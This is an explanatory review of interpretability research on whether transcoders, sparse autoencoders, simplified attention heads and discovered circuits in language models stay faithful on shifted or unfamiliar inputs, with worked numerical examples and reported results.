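ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each number in the input is either 0 or a random value between −1 and 1. Olah trained a transcoder to imitate the network, with a penalty that roughly counts the active features. The transcoder learned the right solution, with one feature for the positive side of each number and another for the negative side.

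He then replaced 5% of the training inputs with a single repeated point,

p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …)

and the transcoder learned an additional feature that recognises p and produces the whole answer:

contribution to y = p × ReLU(λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

The original network treats p like any other input and has no such feature. The transcoder memorised p because of the sparsity penalty, since memorising it takes one active feature instead of the three that the correct mechanism needs. Olah found that the effect depends on the product of how often p is repeated and how strong the penalty is.

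The memorised feature could cause errors on inputs outside the training range. With the invented values λ = 2 and b = 5, its activation on p is 2 × 3 − 5 = 1, because x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 3. This gives the correct output of 1 in each of the first three places. The feature is inactive unless the sum exceeds 2.5, which happens on very few of the random inputs. The input (3, 0, 0, …) is outside the training range, but its sum is also 3, so the feature adds 1 to each of the first three outputs, just as it does on p. The correct second and third outputs are now 0, so the transcoder gets them wrong unless other features happen to cancel the error.

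Language models may well memorise text that appears often in their training data, and a transcoder should then have a feature for that text. But a transcoder can have such a feature even if the model doesn't.

### Does matching every layer help?

Olah gives a reason to think the problem is limited, which is that researchers train transcoders to reproduce the original network after every layer, not just its final output. Sorting algorithms can reach the same result in different ways, but two that had the same memory contents after every step would probably be the same algorithm. However, his own example shows that a transcoder can still differ from the network in how it computes a single layer.

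A cross-layer transcoder's features can write directly to later layers, so it can reproduce a network's outputs while skipping one of the network's steps. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a two-layer network that takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1. The first layer checks whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d. The second layer checks whether both are true. They trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and it reproduced the output of both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the second layer's answer directly. A circuit drawn from this transcoder would have no second step, even though removing the second-layer neuron destroys the original network's answer. Separate transcoders for each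 layer recovered both steps.

Lange and colleagues argue that the training penalty encourages such shortcuts. The penalty depends on the combined length of all the directions a feature writes to, which grows slowly as the feature writes to more layers. A feature that writes a direction of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of 2, whereas four separate features, each writing to one layer, would have a total of 4.

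Lange and colleagues found signs of the same tendency in real models. They examined how Gemma 2 2B predicts the word "sell" in the MIT software licence, which appears in a great many code repositories. The per-layer graph contained general features for lists of present-tense verbs, plus some specific to the licence. The cross-layer graph looked like pure memorisation. The two graphs suggest different behaviour on a new licence. When the researchers made one up, the general features were active there too, and suppressing them changed the form of the verb. But nobody knows the model's true mechanism, and the researchers accept that the cross-layer graph might be correct for the original licence.

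In the online discussion of this work, one commenter cared about unfaithful circuits only so far as they lead to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and proposed testing the small network on inputs other than 1 and −1. Lange and colleagues liked the idea but reported no such test. They replied that two methods of multiplication can agree on every pair of numbers, so a wrong mechanism need not produce wrong outputs. Such a difference would be harmless to someone who wants to predict behaviour. But agreement on familiar inputs does not show whether a difference in mechanism is harmless in this way or is like the memorised point, where the outputs could differ on other inputs.

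### Matching slopes as well as values

As a remedy, Olah proposes training the transcoder to respond to small changes in its input as the original layer does. The Jacobian, J, is a table of slopes that gives the effect of each input on each output. At the repeated point p, the memorised feature with λ = 2 gives the same outputs as the original network but has different slopes. Each of the original network's first three outputs depends only on the corresponding input, so this part of J has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. With the memorised feature, each of the three outputs depends on the sum of the three inputs, so all nine entries are 2.

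Jacobian matching adds a penalty for this difference:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

Computing the full tables would take too much computation for a large model. Olah instead multiplies both tables by a random vector v and penalises the squared difference between the results, which gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant. For instance, if v changes only x₁ by 1 unit, the original slopes give a change of (1, 0, 0) in the first three outputs and the memorised feature's slopes give (2, 2, 2). The squared difference is 1 + 4 + 4 = 9.

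With this penalty, the memorised feature disappeared from the toy model, though the features for the three numbers in p remained slightly distorted. Olah warns that a transcoder might satisfy this penalty spuriously by adding features with large slopes that are barely active, which the sparsity penalty would hardly discourage. He also doubts that an exact match is desirable in real models. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, the Jacobian will contain small slopes belonging to those other features, which the transcoder need not copy. He describes the note as very preliminary and asks readers to place low confidence in all its claims.

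The penalty is also still an average over training inputs. It rules out some mechanisms that give the right values on those inputs, but it does not check the slopes on inputs outside the training data. Adversarial parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights and tests the result against deliberately damaging changes, is meant to constrain the mechanism more tightly.

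## What happens to simplified models and feature dictionaries on shifted inputs?

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) compared small transformers with simplified versions of them on tasks with controlled structure. On most new kinds of input, the simplified versions agreed with the originals less than they did on familiar kinds.

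### Nested brackets

Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and at most 10 levels of nesting. After "( [ ]", the only closing bracket allowed is ")", because the round bracket is the most recent one still open. The researchers scored the models on closing brackets that came at least 10 positions after their matching opening brackets.

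The trained models seem to solve the task in two steps, much like an algorithm people had already written for it. The attention head in the first layer computes the nesting depth at each position. The head in the second layer uses that depth to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

Friedman and colleagues simplified the second head. An attention head computes a query and a key for each position, and it reads most from the positions whose keys best match the current query. In these models each query and key had 32 dimensions. The researchers collected keys and queries from 1,000 training strings and used singular value decomposition (SVD) to rank the directions by how much of the vectors' squared length each accounted for. They kept only the top few directions and ran the model again. In the notation f = g + r, the simplified model computes g, and r is the difference that the discarded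 directions make to the output.

With four dimensions, the simplified model agreed with the original nearly 100% of the time on strings whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training with other bracket types. On strings with new patterns, the original still chose the right bracket almost every time, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Clustering the keys and queries and replacing each with its cluster's centre also produced a gap between familiar and new patterns.

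Much of this gap arose because the familiar test set was too easy, rather than because the unexplained remainder grew off-distribution. Fifteen pairs of brackets can nest in about 9.7 million ways, so only short patterns are likely to turn up twice. The longest string in the familiar test set had 30 tokens, and most training strings were much longer than that set's typical string. When Friedman and colleagues drew fresh strings from the training distribution, nearly all had new patterns, and the results almost matched those for new patterns longer than 32 tokens. The simplified model was therefore already a poor match on ordinary strings. Researchers who check a circuit on a handful of simple prompts could miss a similar mismatch.

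### Deeper nesting

Strings nested more than 10 levels deep differ substantially from the training data. The original models got about 75% of these right, so a faithful simplification must also reproduce their mistakes.

A simplified version with eight dimensions made broadly similar errors but failed on some strings at depths 11 and 12 where the original succeeded. The two models also differed in which brackets they attended to. At shallow depths, when either model made an error, it tended to attend to a bracket two levels too high or too low. This makes sense because one of the strongest directions in the keys and queries encodes whether the depth is odd or even, and a model relying on it could easily confuse depth 6 with depth 8. Beyond depth 10, the simplified model's errors no longer resembled the original's. Studying the simplified model could therefore have explained some of the original's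 errors at familiar depths, but would have led to wrong predictions at greater depths.

Friedman and colleagues also tried a simplification that did not depend on any data. An attention head normally spreads its attention over several positions, but their "one-hot" version put all of it on the position with the highest score. This version matched the original closely on every test set except the deeply nested one, where it was slightly more accurate.

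On strings with familiar depths, the original head puts almost all its weight on the correct bracket, so discarding the other weights changes very little. On deeper strings, the correct bracket often still gets the highest weight, but more of the head's attention goes elsewhere. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the correct bracket is round and gets a weight of 0.98 on a familiar string but 0.4 on a deeper one, where two square brackets get 0.3 each. The square brackets together now outweigh the round one by 0.6 to 0.4, so the original may predict "]", while the one-hot version ignores the square brackets and predicts ")".

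The one-hot result is the clearest case in these experiments of a small unexplained remainder determining behaviour off-distribution. The one-hot version handles deep nesting better than the model does, so anyone who took it for the model's real mechanism would overestimate the model. If the question were whether a safeguard inside a model would hold up on unusual inputs, overestimating the model would be more dangerous than underestimating it.

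### Computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test on a more realistic task, predicting the next character in computer code. They trained four-layer transformers on about 200,000 Java functions, then tested them on new Java functions and on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one attention head at a time by reducing its keys and queries from 64 dimensions to fewer, and counted how often the model's prediction stayed the same among characters the original model had predicted correctly.

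Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on the other languages. The difference was small when the model had to predict spaces or Java's reserved words, which a model can often guess from the few characters before them, and larger when it had to predict closing brackets or names that had appeared earlier in the function.

Repeated names were the most extreme case. Reducing a single head to 16 dimensions cut agreement on them to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in an unseen language. The head behaves like an induction head, which continues repeated patterns. The discarded dimensions already mattered for a quarter of these predictions in Java, so their effect was substantial even before the shift. Disagreement rose by a factor of about 1.6 at most.

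Some shifts made no visible difference. There was no gap on Java functions with deeper nesting than any in training, perhaps because the surrounding text in real code gives other clues about which bracket comes next. Friedman and colleagues also trained models to turn instructions such as "turn thrice" into lists of commands. Simplification did no extra harm when the test used the verb "jump" in combinations absent from training, and slightly more harm when the test used longer examples. In models that handle "jump" well, its embedding lies close to those of the other verbs, so directions fitted to the familiar verbs would probably suit it too. How large a shift looks to a human reader is therefore a poor predictor of the gap, which depends on whether the new inputs make the model rely on directions that the simplification has dropped.

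### Missing data or weak features?

One explanation Friedman and colleagues offer for the gaps is that they chose the directions and clusters from familiar data, so adding examples from the new distribution might close some of the gap. For example, clusters fitted only to depths 1 to 10 don't include one for depth 14.

A model may also represent an important feature weakly. SVD keeps the directions that account for the most squared length, but a feature that accounts for very little of it can still be essential on difficult inputs. This resembles the invented example of an output u + v, where v was always present but tiny on the training data. Adding new data would help only if the feature were strong enough in that data to rank among the directions the researcher keeps.

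The plots of the deeply nested strings are compatible with both explanations. The keys and queries for new depths lay roughly where one would expect from those for familiar depths, but closer together. The model may separate them using directions that the SVD dropped. Refitting the simplification on deep strings would have helped to tell the explanations apart, but Friedman and colleagues did not do this.

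They studied small models trained on narrow tasks and simplified only one component at a time. They suggest that simplifying a whole circuit at once might produce larger gaps. They also used SVD and clustering, which discard much more than a large SAE does, so the sizes of their gaps do not apply to the dictionaries that researchers now fit to language models.

### When the active directions rotate

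Lim and colleagues studied SAEs and transcoders on shifted text. They start from the idea that a model's activations concentrate along a limited number of directions, and that these directions change with the kind of text. A dictionary trained on one kind of text may therefore have the wrong directions for another.

Let P be the distribution of the text on which researchers trained the dictionary, and Q the distribution of the new text. For activations a, define

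M_P = E_P[a aᵀ] and M_Q = E_Q[a aᵀ]

Each of these matrices records how much squared length, on average, the activations have along every direction. Lim and colleagues call this quantity energy. The directions that rank highest by energy are the matrix's leading eigenvectors, and their energies are its eigenvalues, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d. The top r directions span what Lim and colleagues call the active subspace. Write Π_P and Π_Q for the matrices that project an activation onto the active subspace for each kind of text, and Π_D for the projection onto the r main directions of the dictionary. Then

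faithfulness gap = ‖Π_Q − Π_D‖

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The gap is 0 if the dictionary's main directions span exactly the subspace that is active on the new text, and √(2r) if they are all perpendicular to it.

The first proposition limits how far the active subspace can move:

‖Π_Q − Π_P‖ ≤ (2/γ_P) · ‖M_Q − M_P‖

Here γ_P = λ_r − λ_(r+1) is the eigengap, the difference in energy between the last direction included in the active subspace on familiar text and the first one left out. When the eigengap is small, a slight change in the text can swap the two. Suppose we keep one of two directions, with energies 1.01 and 0.99. If the new text moves 0.02 of energy from the first to the second, the active direction turns by 90 degrees. If the energies are 10 and 1, the same change doesn't affect the active direction. The factor 2/γ_P is 100 in the first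 case and about 0.22 in the second.

The second proposition connects the gap to the energy that the dictionary's main directions miss. The projection loss of a subspace is the average squared length that remains after projecting the new activations onto it:

L(Π) = E_Q[‖a − Πa‖²]

The smallest possible loss for r directions is L(Π_Q). Lim and colleagues show that the excess lies between two multiples of the squared gap:

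(γ_Q/2) · gap² ≤ L(Π_D) − L(Π_Q) ≤ ((λ₁ − λ_d)/2) · gap²

where the eigengap and the eigenvalues are now those of the new text. Suppose again that there are two directions, with energies 4 and 1 on the new text, and that the dictionary keeps one direction at an angle θ to the stronger one. The best choice would lose 1 unit of energy, and the dictionary loses 3 sin²θ more. The excess is 0.75 at 30 degrees and 3 at 90 degrees. With only two directions, the upper and lower limits coincide.

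Unlike the reweighting bound, these propositions apply even when some new inputs had no chance of occurring in the familiar data. They require only the two matrices, but they cover only the average energy outside a subspace.

### How far do real dictionaries drift?

Lim and colleagues measured the gap in GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B, with 64 directions in each subspace. They used three kinds of new text: web pages published after the models' training data, financial filings, and prompts designed to make models hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact), which they treat as adversarial. The table shows their gaps converted into overlaps, where 100% means that the dictionary's 64 main directions span the active subspace exactly.

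| Dictionary | Familiar text | Newer web text | Financial filings | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 transcoder | 73% | 70% | 25% | 22% |
| Pythia transcoder | 53% | 41% | 10% | 15% |
| GPT-2 SAE | 26% | 26% | 6% | 6% |
| Pythia SAE | 23% | 19% | 4% | 5% |

The overlap barely changed on newer web text for most of the dictionaries but fell sharply on filings and adversarial prompts. Choosing 64 directions at random would give an overlap with the active subspace of about 8% in GPT-2 and 3% in Pythia. On the filings, the SAEs' main directions were no better aligned with that subspace than random ones.

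However, the argument that shift causes the misalignment requires the dictionary's main directions to start close to the active subspace. This is roughly true of the GPT-2 transcoder, but the SAEs were already poorly aligned on familiar text. An SAE can also use far more than its 64 main directions. The one for Pythia has 65,536 features in a space of 2,048 dimensions, so it can rebuild activations that lie well outside those 64 directions. The projection loss doesn't measure this ability.

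A large fall in overlap need not mean a large fall in faithfulness, then, and the other measurements suggest that it often didn't. Lim and colleagues' main score, normalised comprehensiveness, tests whether a dictionary's top features matter to the output. They run the model on the dictionary's reconstruction, remove the 32 most important features and record the drop in the target token's score:

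nComp = (full score − score without the top 32) / |full score − score without any features|

A higher nComp means that the top features have more influence. With the GPT-2 transcoder, nComp was 1.01 on familiar text, 1.02 on newer web text, 1.03 on filings and 0.74 on adversarial prompts. With the Pythia transcoder, it was 0.75 on familiar text and between 0.83 and 1.09 on the three kinds of new text. With the Pythia SAE, it was 1.44 on familiar text and between 1.43 and 1.69 on new text. Of these nine comparisons, only the GPT-2 transcoder on adversarial prompts shows a substantial loss. The prompts differ between datasets, so small differences mean little, but the results show no sign of a general collapse.

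Comprehensiveness is also a poor measure of the remainder, because it is calculated from the dictionary's reconstruction without comparing that to the original activation. The change in the model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation is more informative. For the Pythia SAE, this change was 0.025 on familiar text, 0.022 on newer web text, 0.017 on filings and 0.025 on adversarial prompts. The SAE's overlap with the active subspace had fallen by about four fifths on the filings and adversarial prompts, yet the average change in loss was no larger than on familiar text. This is evidence against the idea that reconstruction error always becomes more harmful under shift. But it comes from one layer of one small model, and an average over 1,000 prompts could hide a few bad failures.

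### Realigning the dictionary

Lim and colleagues propose the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer to repair a misaligned dictionary. It needs about 2,000 activations from the new distribution but no labels, and it changes only the feature directions in the decoder. The encoder stays the same, so each feature is active on the same inputs and at the same strength as before.

The method begins by estimating the active subspace from the new activations and rotating the dictionary's main directions onto it. Many rotations would do this, and it picks the one that keeps the dictionary closest to its original form. It then refits the decoder W and an offset b to the new activations by minimising

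average of ‖a − Wz − b‖² + λ₁‖(I − Π_Q)W‖² + λ₂‖W − W_rot‖²

where z lists the feature activations, W_rot is the rotated dictionary, and λ₁ and λ₂ here are penalties that the researchers choose, not eigenvalues. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, the second discourages directions outside the active subspace, and the third keeps the result near the rotated dictionary. The minimum has an exact formula, so the method needs no gradient training. It took 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 and 2.9 seconds for Pythia.

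On adversarial prompts, realignment raised the GPT-2 transcoder's nComp from 0.74 to 0.96 and reduced the change in loss from 0.047 to 0.001. Realignment matched or beat retraining the dictionary on the new text in most comparisons. The gains were much smaller on Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model, where nComp rose from 0.789 to 0.794 and the change in loss fell from 0.065 to 0.060. Lim and colleagues chose the method's settings for each dataset by checking nComp and the change in loss on held-out prompts, then used the same two measures to compare it with other methods.

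One of the paper's experiments casts doubt on whether the faithfulness gap explains these gains. Rotating the GPT-2 transcoder without refitting it closed the gap on adversarial prompts, from 7.6 to 0, but nComp fell from 0.74 to 0.44. Refitting without the rotation left a gap of 5.9 but raised nComp to 0.85. The full method, which rotates and then refits, did best, so alignment seems to help as a starting point for the refit. But a dictionary can span exactly the right subspace and still be a bad explanation when its directions within that subspace no longer match the features the encoder detects. Realignment also raised nComp on held-out familiar text, from 1.01 to 1.11 for the GPT-2 transcoder, so part of its benefit doesn't depend on a change of distribution.

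The propositions could not have settled this, because they bound projection loss, not changes in the model's output. Lim and colleagues also bound the change in the model's loss, but they assume that the loss changes by at most a constant K per unit of error in the activation. This bound includes another term for the difference between the projection and the dictionary's actual reconstruction. They don't estimate K, which must be large enough to cover the steepest point that the new inputs reach. A small gap therefore doesn't guarantee which token the model will choose.

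Keeping the encoder fixed also limits the repair, because if no feature responds to something new in the text, changing the directions won't make one respond. The method needs data from the new distribution first, so it can help with a known change, such as a move from web pages to financial filings, but not with an input that nobody anticipated.

### A feature that only knew English

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs as tools for classification and found a feature with this problem. The tests used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations to detect some property of the text. A dense probe can use every dimension of the activation, while an SAE probe uses only a few chosen features. If SAE features correspond to the concepts a model uses, an SAE probe should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the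 training data, and so might work better on new text.

The researchers trained both kinds of probe on Gemma 2 9B and tested them on eight shifted datasets. They changed the language of the prompts in three datasets, and altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters in another three. The other two were existing hard versions of tests on grammar and logical inference. The dense probes generalised better overall.

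One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature did this with an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 on French translations. (AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, and the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. Its automatically generated label, "mentions of living rooms", would lead a reader to expect it to work in French too.

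Kantamneni and colleagues considered whether the SAE probes had relied on accidental patterns in the training data. They had another language model rank each probe's eight features by relevance, then removed the less relevant ones. This raised AUC by 0.024 on the living-room task and by 0.052 on the inference task, much less than the shift had lowered it.

These results do not show that the missing information was in the reconstruction error. When the model processes French, it may represent a living room with other features that the SAE has learned, but that the probe did not select because all its training examples were in English. The SAE probes were also slightly worse than dense ones on ordinary test data, so the shift does not explain all of their disadvantage. The experiment does show that a feature can fit its description on familiar text and fail to fit it on a translation.

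### Does the lost information matter more off-distribution?

A more direct test is to train a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction. If a = â + ε, a probe with weights w on the original activation computes

w · a = w · â + w · ε

A probe trained on â can use every dimension, like an ordinary dense probe, but its input excludes ε. If it does worse than the dense probe, the SAE has discarded something useful.

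Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran this test in their 2025 work on detecting harmful requests. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to trick a model into complying. The 3,850 prompts in the shifted test set came from different sources and used different jailbreaks. Some looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to repeat an alarming sentence in capital letters.

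Dense probes for harmful intent on the original activations were nearly perfect on both familiar and shifted prompts. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features fitted it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on shifted ones. Dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did significantly worse on shifted prompts than those on the original activations. Smith and colleagues take this to suggest that the SAEs discard information relevant to harmful intent.

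Part of the loss came from the SAEs' training data. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat conversations closed about half the gap between SAE probes and dense ones, which fits the earlier comparison of SAEs trained on web text and on chat logs. Adding the probes' own training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant further difference. The comparison also slightly favoured the dense probes, because the researchers had used SAE features to find and remove misleading formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples. The dense probes might otherwise have learned to rely on them.

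The results support the claim that information in the reconstruction error ε can matter more off-distribution, but they don't show that the error itself grew. Suppose the harmful prompts in training express an intention to cause harm and also use certain typical phrases, while the harmless ones do neither. If the SAE captures the phrases but not the intention, a probe on the reconstruction can classify every familiar prompt correctly from the phrases, but it fails on shifted prompts that lack them. The intention could be equally strong in ε on both sets of prompts and matter more on the shifted set only because the phrases are missing there.

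Good performance by a probe on the original activations shows that they contain the relevant information, but the model's later layers may not use it. The probe can also make mistakes that the model does not. To measure how the remainder ε changes, a researcher could train a probe on the original activations, keep its weights w fixed, and compare w · ε on familiar and shifted prompts. Replacing a with â inside the model on the same prompts would then show whether the error changes the model's decision to refuse, rather than only the probe's classification.

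## Do circuits found on one set of prompts hold on another?

Researchers usually find a circuit on prompts built from a few templates, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". A model can often do the same task when the wording changes, but it may use other components. The circuit would then leave much of the model's computation unexplained on text that is ordinary for the model but differs from the prompts used to find the circuit.

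### How GPT-2 small chooses the name

Wang and colleagues described their circuit for choosing the indirect object's name as a simple algorithm: find the names in the sentence, discard any that appears twice, and output the remaining name. In the example, "John" appears twice, so the answer is "Mary".

Duplicate-token heads at the second "John" attend to the first "John" and detect the repetition. Other heads detect it in two steps. Previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" onto the word after it, and induction heads at the second "John" attend to that word. At the end of the prompt, S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) take this signal from the second "John" and make the name-mover heads attend less to "John". The name-mover heads attend to "Mary" instead and copy that name to the output.

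*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested the circuit on prompts where this algorithm should fail. One variant adds the sentence "Mary was happy" just before "John gave a drink to". Both names then appear twice, so the algorithm leaves no name to output. The other variant also adds "Mary sat on a bench", so Mary appears three times. If the heads suppress the most repeated name, the answer should be "John".

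The researchers ran the model and the circuit on 200 prompts of each kind and measured the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John".

| Prompts | Model | Circuit | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.365 |
| Mary appears twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | −0.604 |
| Mary appears three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | −1.947 |

The model still preferred "Mary" on average, but its odds for that name fell from about 33:1 to about 3:1. The circuit's preference hardly changed, so the remainder switched sign and became five times as large, though not large enough to reverse the average answer. A researcher relying on the circuit would have predicted the right name but missed the loss of confidence, while one relying on the written algorithm would have expected the model to fail.

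### Why the circuit did better than the model

Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's high score to the way researchers test circuits, which is to mean-ablate every path outside the circuit. This circuit specifies the word position where each path begins, and only the second "John" has a path to the duplicate-token heads. The ablation removes the signal that "Mary" is repeated too, so the circuit suppresses only "John" and happens to give the right answer.

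One of the S-inhibition heads attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the circuit. Two other S-inhibition heads attend mostly to "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model still favours "Mary".

The researchers then searched for circuits on the new prompts and found the same 26 heads, with 10 extra edges (connections) from the second "Mary" and another 10 from the third. With these edges, the circuits scored 1.621 and 0.974, a little under 80% of the model's scores. The extra edges make "Mary" less likely because they lead the inhibition heads to suppress that name as well.

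Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. This is true of its heads, but someone predicting the model's confidence also needs the missing edges. In the original prompts, "Mary" appears only once, so these edges had no repetition to signal and an ablation would show them as unimportant. Adding a three-word sentence made them matter. The model also did better when "Mary" came first, although the order of the names plays no part in the algorithm, and one early head attended mostly to whichever name came first.

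### New wordings, harder versions and other domains

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports a broader test on GPT-2 small and two larger chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The tasks were choosing the indirect object, addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and recalling what a given box contains after a list such as "The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C". The researchers wrote 32 variants of these tasks that differed in wording, complexity or domain. For each variant, they found a circuit with 5% of the model's edges and scored it on other variants.

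A low score on a new variant says little about transfer if that variant's own circuit also scores badly. The researchers therefore calculated

shortfall = F(new variant's own circuit) − F(transferred circuit)

where F is faithfulness and both circuits run on the new variant's prompts. They counted a failure when the shortfall exceeded the variation they got by resampling the test prompts, typically about 6 percentage points. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither.

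| Model and task | Found on → tested on | Score where found | Score where tested | New variant's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | Names → "Person X" | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Llama, indirect object | Two people → three | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| Llama, indirect object | Three people → two | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Qwen, boxes | First of eight → last | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.93 |
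| GPT-2 small, indirect object | Active, John named first → passive | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.52 |

In Llama, a circuit for addition worked about as well when the question was reworded. It was found on "What is the addition of 20 and 40?" and scored 0.97 on that wording and 0.98 and 1.01 on two others. Circuits for repeated sequences also transferred in both directions between every pair of variants. But in all three models, circuits failed to transfer in either direction between prompts with names and prompts that used "Person X" and "Person Y" instead, though in Llama the shortfalls were only 10 and 14 points.

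The box questions show the largest drop in circuit score in the table. The remainder was 20% of the difference between the full model and the empty circuit on questions about the first box, and 73% on questions about the last. The prompts differ only in which of the eight boxes they ask about, and Qwen usually answers them correctly. The remainder was between 11% and 32% on the second to seventh boxes, so the increase was not gradual.

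The passive sentences show why the comparison with a variant's own circuit is necessary. The circuit found on passive prompts scored only 0.52 on passive prompts, while one found on active prompts scored 0.85. The discovery method apparently missed important edges even though it was run on the right data. A cruder method did much worse, with its circuit for the three-person variant in GPT-2 small scoring −0.85 on that same variant. A low score on new prompts is not evidence that those prompts caused the problem if the circuit also fails on the prompts where it was found.

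The count of 43 may be too high, because the test penalises a transferred circuit only when it scores too low. A Qwen circuit found on lists of eight boxes scored 1.98 on lists of two, while the circuit found on lists of two scored 1.11. The test counts this as a successful transfer, although the transferred circuit's preference for the right answer, measured from the empty-circuit baseline, was almost twice the full model's.

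One variant adds the sentence "Mary was talking on the phone", which makes it nearly the same as Nainani and colleagues' test. The ordinary two-person circuits scored 0.61 in GPT-2 small, 0.83 in Llama and 0.85 in Qwen, and none outperformed the model. The circuits' edges connect whole components regardless of word position, so ablation cannot remove the signal from the second "Mary" alone. This is consistent with Nainani and colleagues' explanation of the inflated scores.

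A single circuit can also combine several mechanisms. In Llama, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on box questions and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, and nearly all its edges were also in at least one of the separate circuits. A researcher could therefore make a circuit cover more by using more varied prompts to find it. But these methods average each edge's importance over all the prompts, so they may only partly recover a mechanism that the model uses on few of them.

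### Looking for the worst prompts

Even on the original template, a circuit can fail badly on particular prompts. To find such prompts, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's for three published circuits, using a million pairs of prompts for each. The circuit's components process one prompt in each pair, while everything outside the circuit takes its activations from the other.

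Besides the indirect-object circuit, they tested two others. One completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year, and the other predicts the next parameter name in the description of a Python function. They first allowed any two prompts to form a pair, then repeated the test with matched pairs, as in the original studies. For the indirect-object task, matched prompts have the same place and object but different names.

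| Circuit | Matched pairs: mean | 99th percentile | Largest | Any pairs: mean | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Python parameters | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

If the model were certain of one name, a divergence of 0.59 would mean that the circuit gave that name a probability of 55%, and a divergence of 8.83 would mean about 1 in 6,800. In one prompt, Stephen and Jacob enjoy themselves at a house, and Jacob then gives a necklace to someone. The model's most likely next word was "Stephen", but the circuit's was "Jacob". The remainder reversed the answer even on this prompt from the task's own dataset.

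Many of the worst prompts involved a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that some components outside the circuit may be active mainly when the object is romantic. This would be a small natural example of the rare branch discussed earlier, but they have not identified the components. All ten of the worst matched prompts they list also contain the phrase "had a lot of fun", so the wording may have contributed too.

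Some of the errors come from the replacement activations. In three of those ten cases, the circuit's wrong answer was a name that also appeared in the replacement prompt. With unrestricted pairs, seven of the ten worst cases for the Python circuit used the same replacement prompt, which has a parameter called "file". The circuit often predicted "file", which was not in the prompt it was completing. A component outside the circuit can therefore affect the answer when it receives unusual information, though it might not on the original prompt alone.

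The circuit for later years held up much better. Even in its ten worst unrestricted cases, its most likely answer matched the model's. The researchers attributed these cases to a mismatch in start years. A start year such as 1694 allows only a few later two-digit endings, whereas the replacement prompts had start years ending in 01, which allow almost any.

A prompt can also receive an extreme faithfulness score when the circuit is not at fault. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that most extreme scores on single prompts arise because the model's own preference is small, as in the AI Safety Camp experiment. This objection does not apply to the KL figures, which are calculated without dividing by the model's preference.

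Testing a circuit on randomly sampled prompts can put an upper bound on how often it fails badly, but only for prompts from the same distribution. The indirect-object dataset contains just eight objects, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso expect the circuit to do worse on prompts outside the dataset.

### Rival circuits

Different circuits can reproduce a model equally well on the same prompts. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with few edges in common can all be faithful to one task. A large network has so many combinations of edges that many of them produce nearly the same output. If the model scores the right answer above the alternatives by some margin, these combinations also give the same prediction.

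An invented example shows how many such coincidences there could be. Suppose 40 edges each add between −1 and 1 to a score, and a circuit keeps 20 of them. There are about 138 billion ways to choose the 20. Each circuit's total lies between −20 and 20, which allows only about 40,000 values at a precision of 0.001. If the totals were evenly spread, more than 3 million circuits would share each value.

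If the edges contributed quite different amounts on a second prompt, only about 86 of these coincidental matches would recur, and probably none would remain after a third such prompt. But the edges probably contribute similar amounts on prompts from the same template, so a thousand prompts that differ only in the names might rule out few more coincidences than one prompt does.

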